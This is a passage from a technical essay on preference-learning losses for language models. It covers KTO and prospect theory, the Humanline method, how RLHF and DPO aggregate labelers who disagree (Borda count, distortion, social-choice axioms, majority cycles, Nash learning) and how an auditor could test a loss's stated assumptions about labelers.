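| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.367 | 0.288 |
| 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.906 | 0.034 | 0.470 | 0.288 |

DPO's loss is the same in the last two rows, but KTO's is higher in the last one because the policy has almost stopped giving an answer that a user liked.

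### Majorities and hard cases

KTO discards information about how many people approve of an answer. When both weights are 1, σ(β(r − z_0)) acts as a forecast that a person will approve. KTO applies the improper linear loss to this forecast, so training pushes it towards 1 whether 51 or 99 per cent of people like the answer.

The weights change the size of the majority required, and loss aversion in KTO increases it. If a share p of people approve, raising the forecast lowers the expected loss only when p is greater than λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). Setting λ_U to 2.25 and λ_D to 1, to match the experiments with money, would require approval from more than 69 per cent of people.

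Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in the curve's flat ends. When β(r − z_0) is −4, a thumbs-up changes the policy only 7 per cent as strongly as it does at the reference point. Training therefore largely ignores approved answers that the policy has made very unlikely, which helps if those labels are mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that training may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier data or single labels.

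### Comparisons with DPO

In the original experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer. When the models had first learned to imitate good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, with a statistically significant difference for two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 per cent with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. It still scored 50.0 when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair. In a test with 214 comparisons per method, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 72.9 per cent of the time, against 62.1 per cent for DPO.

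Later comparisons do not show a general advantage for KTO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports average scores across four models on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, of 8.78 for KTO and 9.05 for DPO. Most of the difference comes from Mistral, where KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three models, the two methods were level or 0.1 apart. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), KTO did worse than the paper's own method on a dataset of human preferences. *Humanline*, which shares two authors with the KTO paper, also found slightly higher scores for DPO.

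The main argument for KTO is now the data it can use. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and KTO does not need equal numbers of each. In one of the original tests, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable answers. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains models to be more factual, says it uses KTO because the method works with single labels and is robust to imbalance.

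### How much of the theory KTO uses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the loss to see which mattered. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO's curve, ln σ, as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
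| Straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-shaped curve seem to help. Loss aversion does not, since accuracy fell on both benchmarks when undesirable answers counted double. The default weights are equal. After adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

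Even with unequal weights, KTO would not reproduce loss aversion exactly. Prospect theory applies λ to every outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's weight depends on the label, so an approved answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its log-ratio is below z_0.

The outcome in KTO is even further from the original theory. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about sums of money, whereas KTO's outcome is a log-ratio that the labeler never sees. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text, and they leave finding the right function to future research.

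### Humanline and perceived probability

KTO leaves out decision weights because people do not see the full range of a model's possible answers. *Humanline*, published in September 2025, puts them back. It also claims that DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO all encode a prospect-theoretic utility, with different value functions and reference points. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average.

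The paper tries to explain why online training, which keeps generating new answers from the current policy, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. Suppose people perceive the model's possible outcomes with distorted probabilities ω, while training uses samples from a distribution Q. The paper proves that the resulting error in utility is at most

√2 · max|v| · √KL(ω ‖ Q)

Samples that match people's perception therefore keep the error small. *Humanline* argues that online samples match it better than offline ones, because perception roughly follows what the current policy can do. This argument relies on an assumption about perception and a plotted illustration, not on measurements of people.

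To imitate perception with any data, *Humanline* approximates the perceived probability of a long answer by p^γ, where p is its true probability and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, people would treat a one-in-a-million answer as one-in-a-thousand. The derivation assumes that almost no probability lies on answers more extreme than the one in question, which can hold for the very best and worst answers but not for typical ones. The approximation magnifies every rare answer, even though rank-dependent weights with the usual shape magnify rare outcomes only at the extremes.

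The resulting sampling rule excludes a token from training if the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy is below a random threshold, or if the inverse ratio is below a second random threshold. If the thresholds do not vary, training uses only tokens whose ratio lies within a fixed band. PPO and GRPO contain a similar rule, called clipping, which engineers introduced to keep training stable. *Humanline* concludes that clipping recovers a bias in how people perceive probability.

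The proof does not support that conclusion. In the paper's model of people, the threshold depends on a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, where γ is at most 1. The proof obtains clipping by letting both parameters grow without limit, which takes them outside the range that describes people. The theorem therefore shows only that clipping and the perceptual rule belong to one family of formulas.

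### The Humanline experiments

The practical method changes an existing loss in two ways. It syncs the reference policy, meaning that every k steps it replaces the reference policy with the policy from the previous step. It also clips the probability ratios before they enter the loss, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

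| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

With these changes, offline training matched online training on this measure, and offline GRPO was more than six times as fast as online GRPO. But without the length correction, KTO with Humanline won 14.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 19.5 per cent for online KTO. The quality of the data also mattered. The larger Gemma-2-27B reached 67.5 per cent with offline answers from one model but only 56.3 per cent with answers from another. With online training it reached 66.5 per cent.

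In an experiment on mathematics problems with checkable answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated new answers 64 times less often than usual. Ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse under this schedule, but with Humanline the model solved 59.3 per cent of the test problems, the same as with frequent sampling. The reference policy had to change more slowly here, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

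Syncing accounted for most of the gain in the AlpacaEval experiments, though clipping was necessary to close the gap. This weakens the case that perceived probability explains the gain, because syncing does not come from the weighting function. The researchers justify syncing by saying that people's standard of comparison changes as the model improves. None of the experiments measured how people perceive a model's range of answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory may not carry over from money to text.

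### Does the fit explain anything?

The claim that common losses encode prospect theory depends on a broad definition. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a loss "human-aware" if it is a weighted average of values v(r − z_0), plus a constant, where v never decreases. (They chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" and do not claim that such a loss reflects a full understanding of people.) DPO fits the definition, with the rejected answer as the reference point and v(z) = ln σ(z).

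Every loss of the form ψ(−Δ) with an increasing ψ also meets the definition, since one can set v(z) = −ψ(−z). The definition even allows v(z) = e^z, under which gains count for more than losses and each further gain counts for more than the last, the reverse of prospect theory. The result is close to the DPO Unchained theorem that any loss fits any choice model, and a developer learns equally little about people from it.

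The conference version, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), also required v to be concave for gains, so that each further gain counts for no more than the last. The revised version drops this condition. The value function that the revised proof gives PPO for good answers would fail the condition because it bends upwards until the clipping limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies the label more narrowly, naming prospect theory as the preference model for KTO but not for IPO, SimPO or ORPO.

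The definition does exclude some losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two methods that fit it, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two that do not. The methods that fit did at least as well at every model size, though the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters or more. With only two methods on each side, other differences between them could explain this result. IPO also seems to fall outside the definition, because its loss rises again once the gap passes one half, yet it scored 8.88 in the MT-Bench comparison, slightly above KTO.

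The results for different versions of KTO are better evidence because they show that the shape of the curve matters, but they do not show that it matters because people perceive value that way. A curve with flat ends also limits the influence of mislabelled records, which would help even if raters had no reference point. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar curve, with a larger weight on failures, for rewards that a program calculates by checking whether an answer follows explicit instructions. No person perceives these rewards, but the curve can still help training by limiting the size of each update and penalising violations more heavily.

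Prospect theory would explain more if it predicted which training loss works best. Researchers could measure how strongly people react when answers fall short of their expectations, build a training loss from those measurements, and test whether the same people prefer the model trained with it.

### Building a bias into a loss

Even if such research found that people are strongly loss-averse about answers, a developer would not necessarily be right to train a model to satisfy that reaction. Suppose a user asks 20 factual questions a day and expects 10 correct answers. One model always gets 10 right. Another gets 15 right on 60 per cent of days and 5 right on the rest, an average of 11. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates, and ignoring decision weights, the steady model has a perceived value of 0 and the other has −1.2. A developer who maximises perceived value would choose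 the model that gives fewer correct answers on average.

The best reply is that the aim is to produce output people value. If someone is more upset by a bad answer than pleased by a good one, the distress is real, and a developer does not serve that person better by ignoring it. The user may also have good reasons to want a model they can rely on. On this view, "bias" only means a departure from expected value, which nobody is obliged to maximise.

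This reply works better for the value function than for perceived probabilities. People can dislike losses without holding a false belief. But *Humanline* describes people as overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes, and someone who thinks a model gives brilliant answers more often than it does is wrong. (Buchak's defence of decision weights does not apply, because it concerns people who know the true probabilities.) A developer could still use distorted probabilities because they improve training, but the justification would be better results, not respect for what people value.

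Giving extra weight to undesirable answers also risks counting loss aversion twice. A user who is very sensitive to disappointment will give a thumbs-down to some answers that a calmer user would accept, so the labels already reflect the user's loss aversion, and the extra weight adds the developer's. If the developer regards the user's sensitivity as a mistake, they can use prospect theory to do the opposite, by modeling how the bias affected the labels and correcting for it.

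KTO largely avoids this objection in its default form because its weights are equal, but it also loses some of the support that the reply would give it. People's values include how much better they think one answer is than another. The labels contain some evidence of this, but a loss that treats 51 per cent approval like 99 per cent approval does not preserve it.

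## One loss for many people who disagree

The theories of choice behind these losses describe how one person chooses, but a preference dataset contains the choices of many people. Even if every labeler follows the BTL model, their pooled choices generally don't, because labelers have different utilities.

Suppose 60 per cent of labelers favour answer A by 2 units of utility, 40 per cent favour answer B by 4 units, and all of them choose by the BTL model. The first group picks A with probability σ(2), or 0.881, and the second with probability σ(−4), or 0.018. The pooled choice probability is

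0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

A wins 53.6 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled records scores A higher by 0.14. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 units.

The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens. A preference of 2 units moves a person's choice probability 0.38 away from 0.5, and a preference of 4 units moves it 0.48 away. The second group's preference is twice as strong but moves the probability only about 1.3 times as far.

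Collecting more records would not reveal the problem, because the data would look the same if every labeler favoured A by 0.14, and in that case A would be better on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from such anonymous records.

The average also assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing in both groups. This cannot be checked from choices alone, because noisier labelers get smaller fitted utilities even if their preferences are just as strong.

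### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted reward ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. In preference data, an answer's normalised Borda count is the probability that a random labeler picks it over another answer drawn at random from the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell connected the Borda count to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

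The proof is short. Training stops changing an answer's score when the model's forecast of how often the answer wins matches how often it does win. If μ(y′) is the probability of drawing competitor y′, this means

Borda count of y = Σ μ(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward. The argument assumes unlimited data, independent draws of the two answers in each pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer independently of the others. The argument also applies to DPO, with the log-ratios as rewards.

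When all labelers share the same utilities, the Borda count ranks answers by those utilities. When they disagree, it can favour an answer that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equal groups have these utilities for summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
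| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate, so RLHF and DPO prefer it.

The ranking also depends on the competitors, as it does for IPO. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 per cent changes which of the other two answers comes first. They also estimated political groups' utilities from answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared as a competitor could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the choice model they used to turn survey answers into utilities.

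### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that

P(A over B) = σ(c · (u(A) − u(B)))

where c measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (They call it β.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average utility it could have had.

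They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. DPO counts as RLHF here because both give the same policy in this analysis. The table assumes unlimited data and no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy.

| c | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
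|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The figures for Nash learning come from the formula

D = (c/2) · (1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

and the upper bound for RLHF is D². If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible answers. RLHF's distortion is always higher than D, and for large c it is at least about c, or twice the figure for Nash learning.

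Distortion rises with c because more reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. Suppose c is 5, and just under 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and every other answer has 0.08. But the minority's strong preference for the special answer and the majority's weak preference against it cancel out, so in any comparison the two answers are equally likely to be chosen. No method can therefore find the special answer except by luck.

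The upper bound for Nash learning comes from an inequality. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(c(u − v)) − ½ ≤ c(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(c) − ½)/c

The number 1/4 is the logistic curve's slope at zero, and ℓ is its average slope over the range of utilities. Let u be a person's utility for an answer from the Nash policy, and v their utility for one from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D. RLHF guarantees only that its answer does well against the competitors in the dataset, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice.

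A limit on movement from the reference policy can make RLHF far worse. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three answers, A, B and C. Suppose c is 10, and almost everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. C beats both A and B almost every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of its few supporters. If C appears 30,000 times as often as A or B in the dataset, comparisons with C determine the rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. If the reference policy almost never gives C, RLHF cannot move far enough to use it and chooses B, although A's average utility is 500 times B's.

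In general, this kind of loss grows exponentially with c. It has no upper limit if the developer also picks the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. Nash learning keeps its bound of D in all these cases.

The exponential result requires an extreme mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. A later paper that shares an author with theirs, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is less critical of RLHF. It analyses a version that clips rewards, and its title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

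All these ratios also depend on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would leave every choice unchanged, but it would reduce the ratio in the coin-toss example from 2.5 (0.20 to 0.08) to about 1.1 (1.20 to 1.08). The bounds are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much users lose.

### Using information about labelers

A developer who knows more about the labelers can do better. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which every type of user judges every pair, and all types are equally common. They look for a direct loss, one that trains the policy without a reward model, as DPO does. They also want the loss to be consistent, meaning that with enough data it yields the policy that maximises average utility minus the usual penalty.

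One such loss uses only the records on which all types agree. Suppose one type favours A by 2 in utility and another favours B by 4. The probability that both pick A is 0.016, and the probability that both pick B is 0.117. The ratio of the first to the second is e^(−2), and −2 is the sum of the two utility differences (A minus B). In general, the log-odds among unanimous records equal the number of types times the average utility difference. A developer can therefore train on these records using the DPO loss with the reward gap multiplied by the number of types.

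The drawback is that most records go unused, since the two types agree on only 13 per cent of them in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that every consistent direct loss must ignore all records with any disagreement. Their proof assumes that there are more than three types, that people choose by the BTL model, and that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign. Under these assumptions, a direct loss can't be both consistent and sample-efficient.

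The researchers tested the consistent loss on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three artificial types of people who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, against 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. But the researchers redrew the judgements on each pair until all the types agreed, so the comparison does not account for the data lost by discarding records.

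The theorem does not apply to a developer who gives up direct training. Such a developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data, but this requires training and storing several models. A developer who knows only which records come from the same person can use pairs of judgements by one labeler to estimate how much utilities vary. Shirali and colleagues use this method to make an approximate correction to DPO.

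A model with information about its users can also give different answers to different people. If half of users want only A and half want only B, a policy that treats everyone the same satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that uses each user's group can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that achieves the bound D within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

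### Axioms for losses

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, instead of by average utility. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks A above B, A must get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must follow that ranking.

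When the reward model can score each answer freely, the BTL fit, like the Borda count, meets the first axiom but not the second. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but B gets the highest Borda count because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins only 60 per cent.

In practice, a reward model cannot score each answer freely. Ge and colleagues assume that it computes a weighted sum of an answer's features, as the last layer of a reward model usually does, and that each voter does the same with their own weights. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, any convex loss can then violate both axioms if it is strictly convex or never decreases as the reward gap becomes more wrong. This includes the logistic and exponential losses.

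A loss can overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this using a single voter and a limit on the size of the weights. The following numbers fit their example.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Voter's value: 0.2 × detail + accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

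A beats both B and C and differs greatly from each in detail, while C differs from B by only 0.1 on each feature. A reward model with a limited total weight lowers its loss most by putting nearly all of that weight on detail, and it then scores B above C. With several voters, no one has to impose the limit, because large weights increase the loss when voters disagree.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles as voters. If a developer wants answers to be helpful, honest and harmless, and answer A is better than answer B on all three, it would be strange for B to get a higher reward. They argue that Pareto optimality matters more in this setting, because unanimity is more common among three principles than among hundreds of people.

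A more flexible reward model does not guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. For linear rewards, they restore unanimity by changing the data instead of the loss. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, with equal differences between the paired answers, training respects unanimous preferences under their assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail.

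The failures are worst cases, and neither paper shows how often they occur in real datasets. Even so, the example suggests a test for developers who train on principles. They can look for pairs on which all the principles agree and check whether the reward model ranks those pairs the same way.

Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a procedure that satisfies both axioms, based on how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote. *Differential Voting* (2026) keeps a loss but designs it to reproduce a chosen voting rule. The sigmoid loss, discussed earlier, comes close to reproducing the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest recorded choices and satisfies majority consistency. If the reward model can score each answer freely, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the scores spread apart in that order. The theorem does not apply to this loss because it is not convex,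 but it is also harder to minimise.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even a developer who knew everyone's utilities would have to decide how to combine them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum and justify it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It concludes that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The indifference condition makes society's utility depend only on the individual utilities, and it must be a linear function of them because expected utility is linear in probabilities.

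The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. It also concerns utilities that represent choices between lotteries, which may differ from the utilities that the BTL model derives from how consistently people choose. If labelers weight probabilities as rank-dependent utility describes, they violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

Shirali and colleagues give another argument for weighted sums. BTL choices do not determine the zero point of anyone's utility. Under their conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities ranks answers the same way wherever the zero points are. This excludes maximising the worst-off person's utility, unless something else fixes the zero points.

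Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between two answers. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, and summarise everything a model does in use as a list of numbers, called its impact. Each person's welfare is linear in the model's impact, though not in its parameters. Linearity in impact makes it easy to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any group.

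In the earlier example with A and B, always giving B raises average welfare by 0.2 relative to a coin toss, but the 60 per cent who prefer A each lose 1 unit. If no group may lose more than 0.5, the best policy gives B 75 per cent of the time, and average welfare rises by only 0.1.

Adding up utilities also rewards exaggeration. If the people who favour A claimed a difference of 3 units instead of 2, the weighted sum would favour A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that letting a randomly chosen person decide removes this incentive, and that a single model can reproduce the expected result. In the example, the model would output A 60 per cent of the time. But this method doesn't account for how strongly people care, which was the reason for adding up utilities in the first place.

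### Majority cycles

Sometimes the majority's preferences don't form a consistent ranking. Three voters are enough to produce the cycle described earlier, if one ranks the replies to the professor A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Noise can make such a cycle harder to detect without removing it. If all three voters choose by the BTL model, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, each majority shrinks from 67 to 53 per cent.

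Since no reward function can reproduce a cycle, the best-fitting BTL model gives all three answers the same score.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how this problem depends on the representation, the list of features that a reward model uses to describe an answer. They split the model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no reward function can fit. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because it reveals more cycles.

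In a three-way cycle with majorities of two thirds, embedding loss and agreement cost add up to 0.057 per comparison whether the representation treats all the answers as the same or separates them. In the first case the total is all embedding loss, and in the second it is all agreement cost.

In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with a representation of intermediate size. Cycles alone cannot explain this. With unlimited data and a flexible scoring function, a richer representation cannot raise the lowest possible loss, because the scoring function need not use the extra features. Limited data or the way they trained the models probably also contributed.

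### Choosing without utilities

Another response to cycles is to stop assigning each answer a score. A general preference model takes two answers and predicts which one people will choose. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that describes each answer by several pairs of coordinates. In the simplest case there is one pair, which places each answer at an angle on a circle, and

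P(A over B) = σ(λ · sin(angle of A − angle of B))

where λ sets how decisive the choices are. Swapping the answers changes the sign of the sine, so the two probabilities add up to one. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle, and with λ = 0.8 each beats the next two thirds of the time. Mathematically, this extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility to preferences that need not be transitive.

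A developer still needs a way to turn predicted choices into a policy. Nash learning treats this as a game in which two players each pick a policy and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Suppose people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent, and C over A 80 per cent. Without a penalty, Nash learning produces a policy that answers A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Any answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture, so no rival policy can beat it. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

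The justification for Nash learning is a form of majority rule, a normative claim about how a group should decide. If one answer beats every other by a majority, and no penalty constrains the policy, Nash learning always gives that answer. This justification needs no theory of why individuals choose as they do, only stable choice probabilities for each pair of answers. The guarantee about average utility needs stronger assumptions, because the bound D requires each person to have utilities and follow the BTL model.

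Majority rule also has drawbacks. In the example where 60 per cent favour A by 2 units and 40 per cent favour B by 4, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, as RLHF would, although B has the higher average utility. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if support for A falls from just over half to just under half, the policy switches from always giving A to never giving it. They propose giving each group's favourite answer a probability related to the group's size. They also show that pairwise data do not always determine those sizes, so the method has to work with estimates of what they could be.

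Benchmark results do not show whether modelling cycles helps. Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method and reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.9 per cent for GRPO with a BTL reward model of the same size. But their method also rescales each dimension of the preference model and adjusts training when one dimension starts to dominate. Two older methods scored lower on this measure with a general preference model than with a BTL one, at both model sizes tested. Umer and colleagues' method averages each answer's scores against the other answers in its group, separately for each dimension. This is close to a Borda count, and in a balanced three-way cycle it gives every answer the same score, as the BTL model does.

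## What an auditor can check when a loss has a stated derivation

A developer who derives a loss from a theory of choice makes claims about people that an outsider can test. Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer health questions. It tells an auditor that it uses the DPO loss with a logistic link, a Kullback-Leibler penalty, and β = 0.1, and that its labelers choose according to the BTL model. It also discloses that it instructs labelers to pick the more accurate and useful answer, and to pick one even if the two seem equal.

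### From the disclosure to a list of tests

The auditor can start by checking the algebra. DPO's loss matches the logistic link, so the disclosure is consistent. If the company had paired that link with the exponential loss, the auditor could find the mismatch without any data.

The auditor needs β to turn the policy's log-ratios into forecasts. If the log-ratios of two answers differ by 6.63, β = 0.1 gives a forecast of 66 per cent. If β were 0.05, the forecast would be 58 per cent. The auditor also needs access to the trained policy and the reference policy to calculate the log-ratios, and a written disclosure does not provide that access.

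The other assumptions are about people. The company's records contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to test most of these assumptions, so the auditor has to collect new judgements.

| Assumption | What it says | Data that would test it | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss and link | Minimising the loss recovers choice probabilities through the stated link | None, only the formulas | The fitted gaps are wrong even with perfect labels |
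| Calibration | Of the choices forecast at 70 per cent, 70 per cent turn out as forecast | New judgements on pairs held back from training | The policy's implied rewards misstate how often people choose each answer |
| Stochastic transitivity | If most people choose A over B and B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as either | Repeated judgements on all three pairs | No single score per answer can represent the choices |
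| Logistic link | The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C | The same judgements | The link is wrong, or the data mix people who differ |
| IIA | Adding a third answer leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | Menus of three, some with near-copies | Scores from pairs do not predict choices from longer lists |
| No abstention | Labelers can always say which answer is better | The same pairs with a "can't decide" button | Some recorded choices are close to coin tosses |
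| Shared utilities | Different groups of labelers value the answers alike | The same pairs judged by each group, with group membership recorded | The scores are a compromise that may describe nobody |
| Stable utilities | People would choose the same way later | The same pairs and people some months later | The policy reflects preferences that people no longer have |
| Instructions followed | Labelers judge accuracy and usefulness | Pairs equal in content but different in length or tone | The reward measures something else |

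The company trained on pairs, so a violation of IIA on menus does not by itself undermine its loss. The violation would matter if the company had built its pairs from menus, by pairing each chosen answer with each one the labeler passed over, or if it claimed that its scores predict choices from longer lists.

Calibration is also a limited test of the link. If every answer appears in only one pair, a flexible model can match each choice frequency with any link by adjusting the gap. The link has testable consequences only when answers recur across pairs, because the gap between A and C must then equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

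### One check with numbers

The auditor picks three answers to a question about a drug's side effects and collects 400 judgements on each pair. Half come from nurses and half from people without medical training. The forecasts come from the BTL model that best fits choices like these.

| Pair | Forecast | All labelers | Nurses | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| B over C | 66% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
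| A over C | 79% | 75% | 99% | 51% |

The forecasts are too low for the first two pairs and too high for the third. Both errors are 4 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce errors of about 2, so they are a warning, but not a strong one.

Stochastic transitivity holds, because 75 per cent is more than 70. The test of the logistic link gives a clearer result. Odds of 7 to 3 on each of the first two pairs imply odds of 49 to 9 on the third, so 84 per cent of people should choose A over C. Only 75 per cent do. On the scale of log-odds the shortfall is 0.60, about three times the typical chance error of 0.19, if the judgements are independent. (An auditor who ran this test on hundreds of triples would have to allow for a few failures by chance.)

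The assumption that fails is that the nurses and the others share one set of utilities. The logistic link describes each group well. Among the nurses, odds of 9 to 1 on each of the first two pairs imply 98.8 per cent on the third, and the observed figure is 99. Among the others, the model predicts 50 per cent and the observed figure is 51. The company might still respond by replacing the logistic curve. A normal curve would not help, since it predicts 85 per cent for the two groups combined. A link estimated from the data could match all three combined figures exactly, but it would hide the cause of the error while improving the forecasts.

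The even split among the people without medical training could mean that they like all three answers equally, or that they can't tell which is accurate. A "can't decide" button would help distinguish these explanations. If most of these people press it, the company has a reason to rely on the nurses for this kind of question, because the instructions asked for accuracy and a forced guess is poor evidence of it.

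### Why the developer has to declare the theory

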